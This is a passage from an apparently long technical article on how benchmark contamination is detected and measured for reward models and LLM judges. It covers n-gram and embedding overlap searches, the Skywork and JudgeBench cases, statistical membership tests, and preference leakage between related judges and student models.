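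Every run of 8 to 13 words contains a run of 7, so in practice a single shared run of seven words is enough for a flag. The longer runs affect only the score. If two prompts share one unbroken passage of L words, with L at least 13 and no repeated phrases, they share L − 6 runs of seven words, L − 7 runs of eight, and so on down to L − 12 runs of thirteen. The total is:

overlap score = 7L − 63

Lambert lists three example matches, with scores of 2,128, 350 and 294. These correspond to shared passages of 313, 59 and 51 words, which are far too long to be coincidences.

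The weak point for mathematics is step 2. The script splits text with a tool from the scikit-learn software library on its default settings. These convert everything to lower case, discard punctuation and keep only words of at least two letters or digits. The words "a" and "I" disappear, and so do "x" and "7", while "12" and "2x" stay. Some invented prompts show the effect:

| Prompt | What the search compares |
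|---|---|
| If x + 3 = 7, what is the value of 2x − 5? | if what is the value of 2x |
| If x − 2 = 1, what is the value of 2x + 9? | if what is the value of 2x |
| Solve 3x + 5 = 20. | solve 3x 20 |

The first two prompts are different problems, with answers 3 and 15, but the search treats them as identical. The third has only three words left, so the script would miss even an exact copy in the training data. The search can therefore miss short equations, and it can't distinguish word problems that differ only in single-digit numbers. Whether matching those word problems is an error depends on the purpose of the search, because a problem with changed numbers still teaches the method.

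### False alarms and misses

Ordinary prose causes false alarms too. "Write a Python function that takes a list of integers and returns" has ten words once the tokeniser drops both "a"s. Any two programming tasks that begin this way will match, even if one is to find the largest number and the other the median.

A longer minimum run reduces accidental matches. *Tmax* (2026), a set of training tasks for agents that work in a computer terminal, required a run of 13 shared tokens and found no overlap with its two test sets. But a longer minimum also misses more edited copies. Changing every tenth word of a prompt leaves runs of only nine words, so a thirteen-word search misses a copy that a seven-word search would find.

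Another approach gives common phrases less weight. The search in *IronLLM* (2026) uses runs of only five words but counts rare ones more heavily, and it also compares the reference answers. Two programming tasks with the same stock opening would get a low score unless they had something more distinctive in common.

No value of n lets an overlap search catch every paraphrase. A careful rewording can keep the problem and its answer while sharing no run of seven words with the original. A translation shares almost nothing with the original except numbers and names. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a training corpus machine-translated into 36 languages, avoids part of this difficulty by searching the English documents for test items before translating them.

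### The Skywork case

In October 2024, two Skywork reward models held first and seventh place on the RewardBench leaderboard. Liu and colleagues had trained them on about 82,000 preference pairs from public datasets. A third of the pairs came from Magpie Ultra, whose prompts are synthetic. Its makers gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, a chat template with no message in it, and the model filled in a user's question. The model then wrote several answers, and another reward model, ArmoRM, scored five of them. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the winner and loser of the preference pair.

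The script found that 5,402 training prompts matched 673 RewardBench prompts, even though nobody had copied a benchmark into this data. Lambert wrote that such a dataset was the last place to expect contamination. Of the 673 RewardBench prompts, 79% came from the mathematics subset (233) and the code subsets (297).

The number of distinct test problems is probably much smaller than 673. The 297 code matches are spread over six programming languages, with 44 to 53 in each. RewardBench uses the same programming problems in all six, so these matches may represent only about 50 problems. The script also counts matches separately for each source, so a test prompt that matches two sources is counted twice.

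Lambert suspects that Meta trained Llama on some of these prompts, and that the model reproduced them when it had to invent a question. This would be the same behaviour that *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* later reported in base models. The test and the training data may also share a source. Some RewardBench prompts come from an earlier test called LLMBar, which took them from Alpaca, a widely used training set. Llama could have learned those prompts from Alpaca without being trained on a benchmark.

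Liu and colleagues removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra and retrained both models on the remaining 77,000 pairs. Removing them cut the number of matching training prompts by 92%, from 5,402 to 445. The number of RewardBench prompts with at least one match fell much less, from 673 to 460, because most of the affected test prompts also had a match in another source. The table shows the scores before and after the removal, with results on RewardBench 2 from Malik and colleagues in the last row.

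| | Llama 8B, original | Llama 8B, cleaned | Gemma 27B, original | Gemma 27B, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench average | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| Safety | 90.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Chat | 95.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 87.3 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| RewardBench 2 average | 73.1 | 71.7 | 75.8 | 75.3 |

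Removing the matches raised both averages and both reasoning scores. If the matches had inflated the scores, removing them should have lowered the averages, and the reasoning scores most of all.

The most likely reason is that the prompts leaked without the test's labels. The answers in Magpie Ultra came from Llama and the verdicts from ArmoRM, not from RewardBench. A familiar prompt doesn't help a scalar reward model unless the answers that came with it also teach something, because the term a(x) cancels. The answers may have taught a little, since Llama could have memorized the solutions to some mathematics problems along with the questions. The script compares only prompts, so it can't show whether this happened. There was little room for improvement in any case, because both models scored above 96% on reasoning without the removed pairs.

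The 460 test prompts that still had a match could in theory have kept the scores high. To check, Liu and colleagues also removed every remaining matched pair and trained again, and the results were virtually identical.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the scores went up because many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that differ from RewardBench's. The RewardBench 2 results are compatible with that. The cleaned models did slightly worse there, so the removed pairs may have been useful in general but unhelpful for the first benchmark. However, the retraining also used a small validation set to decide when to stop, while the paper describes the original training as two full passes through the data. With one published result per version, a difference of half a point could come from that change or from chance.

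The evidence against a large inflation is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of the small rise. The RewardBench 2 scores are further evidence against a large inflation, because an inflated model should do worse relative to its cleaned version on new prompts, and the original models did not. The Preference 700K results also suggest that the inflation is not large. That dataset contains 15,349 prompts that match 800 RewardBench prompts, and both numbers are higher than for the Skywork data, but the same two base models scored only 86.9 and 88.1 after training on it. This comparison is weak evidence by itself because the two datasets differ in many other ways.

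The Skywork data overlapped with the test, but there is no good evidence of leakage as defined here, because the overlap was not shown to raise the score. The leaderboard's maintainers flagged models known to have used the data, which seems reasonable because readers cannot retrain the models to find out whether the overlap mattered.

### New prompts for RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues avoided most of this problem in RewardBench 2 by using mostly unreleased prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased questions that people had typed to a chatbot, taken from the pipeline behind WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Most of the remaining prompts come from CoCoNot, an existing dataset on when models should refuse, and the team wrote about a hundred more by hand. Of the eight earlier reward-model tests in the paper's comparison, only one used unseen prompts.

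Malik and colleagues then compared the prompts with twenty widely used tests of language models and made sure that none overlapped. They wanted to know whether a reward model's high score on their benchmark predicts good results on those tests for the language models that developers train with it. If the benchmark had borrowed its mathematics questions from a popular mathematics test, a reward model that had seen those questions might do well on both, and the correlation would look stronger than it is.

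This check does not cover preference datasets that developers use to train reward models. The benchmark's prompts were unreleased at first, which gave good protection against overlap with these datasets, but the benchmark is now public. Synthetic data from a newer model could contain the benchmark's prompts, by the same route that Lambert suspects in the Skywork case.

Testing on new prompts can also reveal overfitting that a text search would miss. Developers often try many versions of a reward model and keep the one with the best benchmark score, which fits the model to the test even if the training data shares no text with it. Liu and colleagues compared eight loss functions on RewardBench. They later filtered their data further and scored 96.8, but withheld the model, partly because they could not tell whether the gain was real or came from overfitting. Malik and colleagues found that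 scores on the two versions of RewardBench were less closely related for other developers' models than for their own, which they had not tuned to the first version. They see this as a possible sign that other developers had optimised for the first version.

### Searching by meaning

To find reworded copies, a search has to compare meanings. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, and it equals 1 when the directions are identical.

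*StepGuard* (2026) describes such a check for a learned evaluator that judges whether each step of an AI agent is safe. The developers found the most similar training example for every test example. When they compared only the users' instructions, at most 0.3% of the test examples had a match with a similarity of 0.90 or more. Similarity was higher when they included the descriptions of the agent's tools, because many tools work alike. The developers acknowledge that they could not tell from similarity alone whether this was leakage through a shared template or a normal feature of the task. They therefore also trained a version of the model on filtered data, and its results were not systematically worse.

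Another option is to let a language model read the suspicious pairs. An LLM judge is too expensive to run on every combination of training and test item, so cheaper searches have to make a shortlist first. *IronLLM* sends training instructions with a similarity above 0.8 to a judge and then to a human. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), published in October 2026, documents the most detailed version:

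1. Reduce each training sample to its question and strip out text that recurs throughout its dataset, which removes many stock phrases.
2. Compare it with every benchmark question in two ways. One measure is the share of the question's runs of 8 and 13 words that appear in the sample. The other is the highest cosine similarity between any two passages of about 500 characters.
3. For each benchmark question, shortlist the 20 samples with the highest combined score and the top two on each measure. Drop those with a similarity below 0.75 and a word overlap below 0.5.
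4. Show each remaining pair to Claude Opus 4.6, which chooses a label and rates from 0 to 4 how unfair an advantage the sample would give.
5. Delete the sample if the label indicates contamination and the rating is 3 or 4.

A training problem counts as contamination if it directly copies a test problem, if it paraphrases one, if solving it also produces the test answer ("answer leakage"), or if it differs from a test problem only in surface details or numbers ("method leakage"). Samples that only share a topic or format with the test can stay.

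The pipeline deleted 20,671 samples, or 0.09% of the data. These samples matched 6% of the benchmark questions, including a quarter of MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Some were MATH-500 problems translated into Chinese with a new final question, such as the sum of the numerator and denominator of the original answer. An n-gram search would have missed these versions, although a model can still learn the original answer from them.

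The NVIDIA team measured how much the pipeline misses by altering the questions of two benchmarks in 13 ways and mixing them with unrelated questions from similar tests. Word overlap alone found about a quarter of the altered questions, and embeddings found about half. The judge found 87.5% of those from Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has computer tasks with long descriptions, and 79.1% of those from GPQA Diamond, which has short science questions. It wrongly flagged one of 12,763 unrelated questions. The next table shows, for some of the 13 changes, how often at least one of the three signals found the altered question.

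| Change to the question | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact copy) | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Only the beginning kept | 90.2% | 68.8% |
| More general version of the problem | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Words deleted at random | 67.1% | 55.3% |

Some of the missed questions were so heavily altered that they no longer identified the original, so the true miss rate for harmful copies is probably lower. But real contamination may take forms that the team did not think of. The judge can also find only copies that are on the shortlist, so if a question has far more copies than the shortlist has places, some could remain in the training data. In the Skywork data, affected test prompts had an average of about eight matching training prompts.

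The pipeline has two larger gaps for learned evaluators. It compares only questions, so it cannot detect a preference pair that repeats a test's answers or verdict. Also, none of the 30 benchmarks NVIDIA checked tests reward models, so anyone training a reward model on this data would have to repeat the search with RewardBench 2 or JudgeBench.

### What a word search leaves behind

Many developers still rely on matching words, because it takes little enough computation to run on trillions of words. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) describes a careful version used for a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The search looks for a shared run of eight tokens and extends each match as far as it goes. It then calculates a score in which rare phrases count for more and short test items need a closer match. A document that copies only the question scores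 lower than one that also contains the answer. The developers removed every document with a score of at least 0.85.

The developers first scanned the data for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which they report results. In the 30 datasets where removal had finished, they removed 197,149 matches, found in 88,625 documents. MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two tests of general knowledge, accounted for 85% of the matches. Most of the matches were nearly exact copies, as expected with a threshold of 0.85. The developers state that the search will not find paraphrased or translated items.

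That blind spot matters more as models write more of the training data. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon training data are synthetic, and a model that has memorised a test question can produce a reworded version as easily as an exact one. A team that builds a judge on K2-Horizon also inherits any leaked questions from benchmarks outside the 18, which may include the tests it plans to use for the judge.

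The team can at least look for overlap, because the developers have released or named most of the data. This isn't possible for Llama and Gemma, the base models in the Skywork case. Liu and colleagues could clean their own 82,000 pairs, but not the text that Meta and Google had already used to train those models. To learn anything about that text, a tester has to query the model itself.

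## How leakage is tested when the training data are hidden

What a tester can learn by querying a model depends on what the model returns. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes three levels of access: white-box access to the model's weights, gray-box access to the probability it gives each token, and black-box access to only the text it writes. A scalar reward model does not fit these levels well because, even if its weights are public, it returns one number per answer and no probabilities for text.

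There are four main families of test, and each rests on an assumption that can fail.

| Test | What the tester compares | Main assumption | Use on a scalar reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchangeability | Probability of the test file in its published order and in shuffled orders | The order of the items carries no information | Only on its base model |
| Likelihood or membership | Probability of the test items and of similar unseen items | The unseen items are equally predictable | Only in an adapted form |
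| New items | Accuracy on the public test and on items written after training | Both sets are equally hard | Yes |
| Perturbation | Accuracy on original and altered items | The change doesn't make the items harder | Yes |

### The exchangeability test

Most benchmark files list their items in an arbitrary order, a property statisticians call exchangeability. A language model that has never seen the file should not assign the published order a higher probability than a random one, but a model trained on the file may have learned which item follows which. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) bases a statistical test on this difference.

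The simplest version joins all the items into one long text and computes the log probability that the model gives it. It then does the same for m shuffled versions:

p = (number of shuffled orders more probable than the published order + 1) / (m + 1)

If the published order scores higher than all 99 shuffled orders, p is 0.01. A model that wasn't trained on the file would produce a value that low only 1% of the time, so the tester knows the false-alarm rate in advance. But with m shuffles, p can't fall below 1 / (m + 1), and each shuffle requires running the model on the whole file again.

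Oren and colleagues therefore prefer a second version, which splits the file into shards. A file of 1,000 items might become 50 shards of 20. For each shard, the tester takes the log probability of the published order and subtracts the average log probability of about 50 shuffled orders. A t-test then checks whether the average difference across shards is above zero. If the 50 shards' differences had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 5, t would be 2 / (5 / √50) = 2.8, and p would be about 0.003.

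To check the method, the team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, including each set between 1 and 100 times. The method gave p-values near zero for every set that appeared ten times or more, and it sometimes detected sets that appeared only twice. One p-value was 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which the simple version would need about 50 billion shuffles to reach. The team then checked four public models and found little evidence of widespread contamination.

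*MEGAVERSE* (2023) later ran the test on multilingual benchmarks and flagged every model it tried except the base version of Gemma. Some of these flags may not indicate leakage. XQUAD, one of the flagged benchmarks, has several questions about each passage. If the file keeps those questions together, even a model that had never seen it would assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one, because neighbouring items share names and topics. Oren and colleagues avoided this problem by shuffling their test sets before training on them, but nobody can do that for a benchmark that is already public.

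The test also misses leaks that don't preserve the order of the benchmark's examples. Fine-tuning usually presents examples separately and in random order, so a model can learn every item without learning the sequence. For a scalar reward model, the test can therefore show only whether the underlying language model was trained on the benchmark file before reward training. It can't detect leaked preference pairs, and a positive result doesn't show how much the leak raised the score.

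### Likelihood and membership tests

Training makes a model's training texts more probable, so an unusually high probability suggests that a text was in the training data. Membership inference uses this to classify individual items as seen or unseen. The simplest detector uses the average loss, which is low when the model assigns the text a high probability. Min-K% uses only the least probable tokens, since an unseen text is likely to contain a few surprising words. Both can wrongly flag a predictable text as memorised. LiRA reduces this problem by comparing the model with a reference model.

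Preference data come in pairs of answers. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) points out that earlier membership tests ignored this structure and introduces one that uses it. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) defines the goal as finding out whether a particular prompt with its two answers was used to train either a reward model or the language model.

*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) applied the preference-data test to language models trained with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. When the models had learned from synthetic pairs instead of the private originals, the test did little better than guessing at separating 1,000 training pairs from 1,000 held-out pairs. Models trained with direct preference optimization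 still give probabilities for text, unlike scalar reward models.

For a scalar reward model, the natural substitute is the gap between its scores for the chosen and rejected answers. Training widens this gap on the training pairs, so leaked pairs should have larger gaps than similar unseen pairs. An average gap of 3 points on a benchmark would be suspicious if the average were 1 point on new pairs made in the same way. But a large gap may only mean that a pair is easy. Putting the scores on the same scale as those of a reward model that had not seen the benchmark, and then comparing the gaps, would help distinguish leakage from easy pairs.

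### How further training hides leaked items

Developers often continue training a model after test items have leaked into its training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* tested how this affects ten detectors. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half of the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. They then tested how well each detector could distinguish these questions from the other half. The measure was again AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

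| Detector | Right after the leak | After reinforcement learning on clean questions |
|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Three loss-based detectors, average | 0.73 | 0.58 |

Five of the other six detectors performed close to chance from the start, and the sixth fell from 0.66 to 0.58. After a longer training run of 156 steps, the loss-based detectors scored near 0.5.

After the same reinforcement learning, the model trained on the leaked material still averaged 45.6% on the benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model that had never seen the test questions. This advantage had shrunk from about 9 points to 5. The loss-based detectors lost most of their ability to detect the leak, while LiRA kept most of its ability. Further supervised training on clean examples did not hide the leak.

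The researchers trace the effect to clipping, a rule in many reinforcement learning algorithms that limits how much a single answer can change the model. The loss detector's AUROC fell by 0.14 with clipping but by only 0.02 without it. They argue that clipped training raises the model's confidence more on unseen questions than on leaked ones, which shrinks the difference that detectors rely on.

Detection was even harder when the leak came in the final step of training. The team took models that already reasoned well and trained them further on test questions with worked reasoning. The average score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet nearly all the detectors did about as well as guessing. The model had also become more confident on the half of each benchmark it had not seen.

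This carry-over between halves can be very large. In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) trained Mistral-7B on part of TruthfulQA and tested it on other items from the benchmark. Its accuracy was 86.1%, compared with 26.9% for a model trained without TruthfulQA items. On MMLU, the same procedure raised accuracy only from 40.6% to 47.5%, probably because MMLU covers 57 subjects and learning some of its items teaches less about the rest.

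Reinforcement learning can make some leaks easier to detect. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) describes several studies in which this happened when the leaked items were used in the reinforcement learning itself. The model's reasoning on the rewarded items became less varied, and detectors designed to look for this change could find it. Whether a leak is detectable after reinforcement learning therefore depends on when the items leaked and what the detector measures.

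Detectors also often fail outside experiments built around a single leak. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested three recent methods on models that had been through several stages of training, and the methods solved only 201 of 335 detection problems. None could reliably identify which split of a benchmark a model had trained on. This is a serious weakness because training on a benchmark's training split is often legitimate, while training on its test split is not.

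A failed search for leakage is weak evidence that the training data were clean. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues reviewed 50 papers in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* and found that detection methods depend on assumptions that may not hold in every setting. According to Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, a 2026 review of 55 studies by Nourbakhsh and colleagues concluded that no existing method is consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access and stages of training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends treating "no contamination detected" as a statement about one method with one level of access.

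### Comparing scores on new items

A model cannot have trained on questions written after its training ended. If it does much better on a public test than on new questions of the same kind, leakage is one possible reason. This comparison needs only the model's answers or scores, so it works for both LLM judges and scalar reward models.

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, generate a new test every six months from recent research papers. A program hides or rearranges sentences from a paper, and the model has to put them in order, fill the gaps or choose the next passage. The team keeps the test private until it has been used, then publishes it. For a public and a private test in the same field, their main measure is:

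score = 2 × (public accuracy − private accuracy) / (public accuracy + private accuracy)

A model that gets 90% on the public test and 60% on the private one scores 0.40, as does a model that gets 75% and 50%. Either result could occur without leakage if the private test is harder. Putting sentences in order is also a different skill from solving mathematics problems. The score is more useful for comparing models than for judging one model alone.

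The same difficulty arises with reward models. Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. That drop could have occurred without any leakage, since the new items are harder and guessing yields 25% instead of 50%. It would be stronger evidence of leakage if one model fell much further than others that had started at the same level.

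*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) searches a large pool of prompts for the answer pairs on which two reward models disagree most, instead of using a fixed test. A strong LLM decides which model is right, and a Bradley-Terry model combines these results into a ranking. Memorising an old benchmark gives little advantage here, but any errors the LLM judge makes can affect the ranking.

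### Changing the items

A perturbation test changes something in existing test items that should not affect the right answer. A model that relied on memorised wording should do worse on the changed items. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, had GPT-4o reword 100 MMLU questions and gave both versions to six models. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the original questions to 56.4% on the reworded ones. Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell by 13.5 points, but GPT-4o's rose by 8.9.

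Memorisation can't explain a higher score on the reworded questions, so something else must have affected the results. GPT-4o wrote the new versions and may have phrased them in a way that made them easier for it to answer. Chance alone could also easily move a model's accuracy by up to 10 points either way if the rewording changed whether it was right on a quarter of the 100 questions.

Reddy M and Karmakar also hid a word in each question or one of its wrong answer options, and had the models fill in the missing text. They flagged 72.5% of cases as signs of memorisation. That figure is probably much too high, because people and models can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. This version of the test also doesn't work on a scalar reward model, which cannot write the missing text.

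Some leakage tests work on models that return no text. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that only chooses among given options or assigns scores and probabilities. Jev correctly answered 94.3% of MMLU's calculation-heavy questions and 91.3% of the others, although its developer lists arithmetic as a weakness. Two open comparison models found the calculation-heavy questions harder, as expected.

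The team first moved every answer option to a different letter. Jev's accuracy stayed at 94.3%, so it had not just memorised the letters. When they hid the questions and showed only the subject and the options, accuracy fell to 31.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The options alone were therefore not enough to identify the answers. Neither result rules out that Jev memorised questions together with their answers. Deußer and colleagues suggest changing the numbers in the problems, which would make a memorised answer wrong.

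Testers can adapt the same methods to reward models. They could hide the prompt and have the model score the two answers without it, or change the numbers in a problem and in both answers. Each edit needs checking, because a model may also do worse if the altered text is unclear.

### A redundant instruction in JudgeBench

In July 2025, Skywork released a second series of reward models. The flagship, a small scalar model built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on 40 million preference pairs, beat the previous best results on all seven benchmarks that Skywork reported. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) found this hard to believe, particularly on JudgeBench, whose difficult problems should favour models that reason at length. Skywork had not released the training pairs, so Wang looked for indirect evidence of leakage.

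The knowledge section of JudgeBench has 154 pairs of answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The prompts end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the final answer five times, as in "KKKKK". The repetition probably made it easier to extract the answers automatically. Wang deleted the instruction from the prompts and the five-letter strings from the answers. Each answer still gave its chosen letter once, so the edit should not have changed which answer was right.

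The table shows the results for five Skywork models. The last column shows what share of each model's lead over guessing (50%) disappeared after the edit.

| Model | Original | Edited | Drop in points | Drop in items | Lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, version 2, 40 million pairs | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 | 21 | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, version 2, 26 million pairs | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 | 7 | 19% |
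| Qwen3 8B, version 2 | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 | 9 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, version 0.1 | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 | about 8 | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, version 0.2 | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 | 9 | 60% |

Wang concluded that the flagship was substantially more overfitted to this part of JudgeBench than the other models, though he called the design imperfect. The flagship's score dropped by far the most points, but version 0.1, which had the RewardBench overlap described earlier, and version 0.2, its cleaned successor, lost a larger share of their lead over guessing. Both started only slightly above guessing, so their scores could not have fallen much further.

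The number of items is also small. A net drop of 21 could mean that 21 correct verdicts became wrong, or that 31 became wrong and 10 wrong ones became right. The published totals don't show which. Under either assumption, the flagship's drop is too large to be chance. It is 12 to 14 items larger than each of the other models' drops, but that difference is less certain. It is about 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors if no verdicts improved and 1.5 to 1.7 if ten improved in each model, treating the models' changes as independent. Wang chose JudgeBench because the flagship's score there looked surprising, which makes it somewhat more likely that luck had raised the original score.

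There are three main ways to explain the flagship's drop:

- JudgeBench itself leaked into the training pairs, and the edit made the items harder to recognise.
- The training pairs included similar questions with the same five-letter instruction, and the model learned to rely on that template.
- The edit made the items harder. A scalar reward model computes its score at the end of the answer, which is where one would expect to find the five-letter string. Without the string, the model has to find the chosen letter elsewhere.

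The third explanation, added difficulty, probably accounts for some of the drop in every model. Skywork released the data for version 0.1 in September 2024 and JudgeBench came out in October, so a leak from the finished benchmark is unlikely to explain why that model lost about 8 items. But added difficulty doesn't easily explain the contrast between the two version 2 Llama models. They share a base model and a training method, and differ mainly in the flagship's 14 million extra pairs. The flagship was 9 items ahead before the edit and 5 behind after it. If that reversal isn't chance, the flagship learned something from the extra pairs that depended on the instruction.

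That could be either JudgeBench or its template. Chai and colleagues' TruthfulQA result shows that training on similar items can raise a score enormously without any of the tested items leaking. Complete leakage might even produce a smaller drop than template learning, because the edit left most of each prompt and answer unchanged, and the model could still recognise them. Three further experiments would help to separate the explanations:

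| Experiment | If JudgeBench leaked | If the model learned the template | If the edit made items harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same edit to new pairs with the same instruction | A drop like the other models' | A large drop | A large drop |
| Replace the five letters with "Final answer: K" | Possibly a large drop | A large drop | Little or no drop |
| Reword the questions but keep the five letters | A large drop | Little or no drop | Little or no drop |

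Skywork does not appear to have replied publicly to Wang. The abstract of a later conference version of its paper, *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, attributes the models' results to the amount of data and careful curation, and does not address leakage. An overlap search would still require the unreleased training pairs, but anyone can run these three experiments on the published model.

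## When the judge is related to the model it grades

A model's score can be too high even when no test item has leaked into any training data. Developers often train a new model, called the student, on answers from a stronger model, the generator. If the generator later serves as the judge, the student may score well partly because it has picked up the judge's habits. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage*. By their definition, preference leakage occurs when a judge related to the generator scores the student's answers higher, because of that relation, than an equally able, unrelated judge would.

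A judge is related to the model it grades if they are the same model, if one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its output, or if both belong to the same family, as two versions of GPT do.

Preference leakage differs from test-set overlap, which involves shared items that an overlap search can look for. A student model can learn a judge's preferences from prompts that have nothing in common with the test. Preference leakage also differs from self-preference, in which the judge grades its own answers. Here the answers come from another model, so removing the judge's own entry from a leaderboard does not solve the problem.

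### An experiment with three generators

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. Both were base models, so they had not been through instruction tuning, which might already have exposed them to other models' text. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the trained models against each other on Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions).

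The preference leakage score compares how two judges, i and j, rate each other's students. If WR(i, j) is the win rate that judge j gives to the student of generator i, then:

AVG(i, j) = (WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)) / 2

score = ½ × [(WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i)]

These are the AlpacaEval results for two of the Mistral students:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
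|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Average | 45.95% | 54.05% |

Each judge gives its own student 9.15 points more than that student's average. Relative to the averages, the increase is 9.15 / 45.95 = 19.9% for one student and 9.15 / 54.05 = 16.9% for the other, and the mean of the two is 18.4%.

Without ties, the formula simplifies to d / (4a(1 − a)), where d is the gap between the two judges' win rates for one student (here 18.3 points) and a is that student's average win rate. For evenly matched students this is almost exactly d, so a score of 18.4% means that changing the judge moves a student's win rate by about 18 points. The score does not show how much each judge contributes to that gap. Each could overrate its own student by 9 points, or one could be fair and the other could overrate its own student by 18.

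The next table averages the two tests and includes a later extension with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Generators, also used as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
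| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Both judges can be biased even when the score is near zero. If GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 favor similar answers, each will rate the other's student as highly as its own, and the score will be zero even if both overrate these two students compared with other models' students.

The size of the effect also depends on the judging prompt. Rewording the prompt raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%, while the AlpacaEval scores moved by less than 3 points.

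### Closer relations and different kinds of training

Li and colleagues then varied the relation between judge and generator, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | The generator judges its own student | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | The judge's first student writes the training answers for a second | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | As above, with different prompts | 22.3% |
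| Same family and series | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judge | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judge | 2.8% |

An extra generation of training removed very little of the effect. The drop to 2.8% may overstate how quickly the effect declines within a family, because the judges in that test were older and probably weaker. A judge that chooses at random more often gives win rates closer to 50%, which shrinks the gap regardless of its bias.

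How the student learned mattered as much. The 23.6% score came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to reproduce the generator's answers. The score was 5.2% with direct preference optimization, and −2.7% when the student saw four of the generator's answers as examples in the prompt but wasn't trained on them.

Li and colleagues attribute the lower score for preference training to the method, since a student that learns from pairs may copy less of its training data. But the data also differed, because these students first learned from human-written answers and the generator then only chose between two responses to each prompt. Its choices may carry less of its style than its writing does, which could also explain the lower score.

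The effect grew as the generator's text made up more of the training data, and Li and colleagues found no threshold below which it disappeared. Smaller students tended to show slightly more of it, such as 26.8% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 23.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Memorisation of test items usually increases with model size. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn surface features that recur throughout the data. The effect was weakest on mathematics questions and stronger on programming and writing.

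### Why judges do not recognise their students

Earlier research found that judges can recognise their own writing and tend to favour it. To see whether recognition also explains preference leakage, Li and colleagues asked each judge whether a response came from a model trained on its data. The judges were right 41% to 53% of the time on single responses and 30% to 52% on pairs, no better than guessing. But BERT, a small language model trained as a classifier, identified which of three student models wrote a response 82.4% of the time, against 33% for guessing.

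The comparison favoured BERT, which was trained on 80% of the students' responses, with labels. The judges had no examples, so even a judge that detected a distinctive style could not match it to a model. Llama 3.3 scored 30% on pairs, so far below chance that it may have detected a difference and attributed it to the wrong student.

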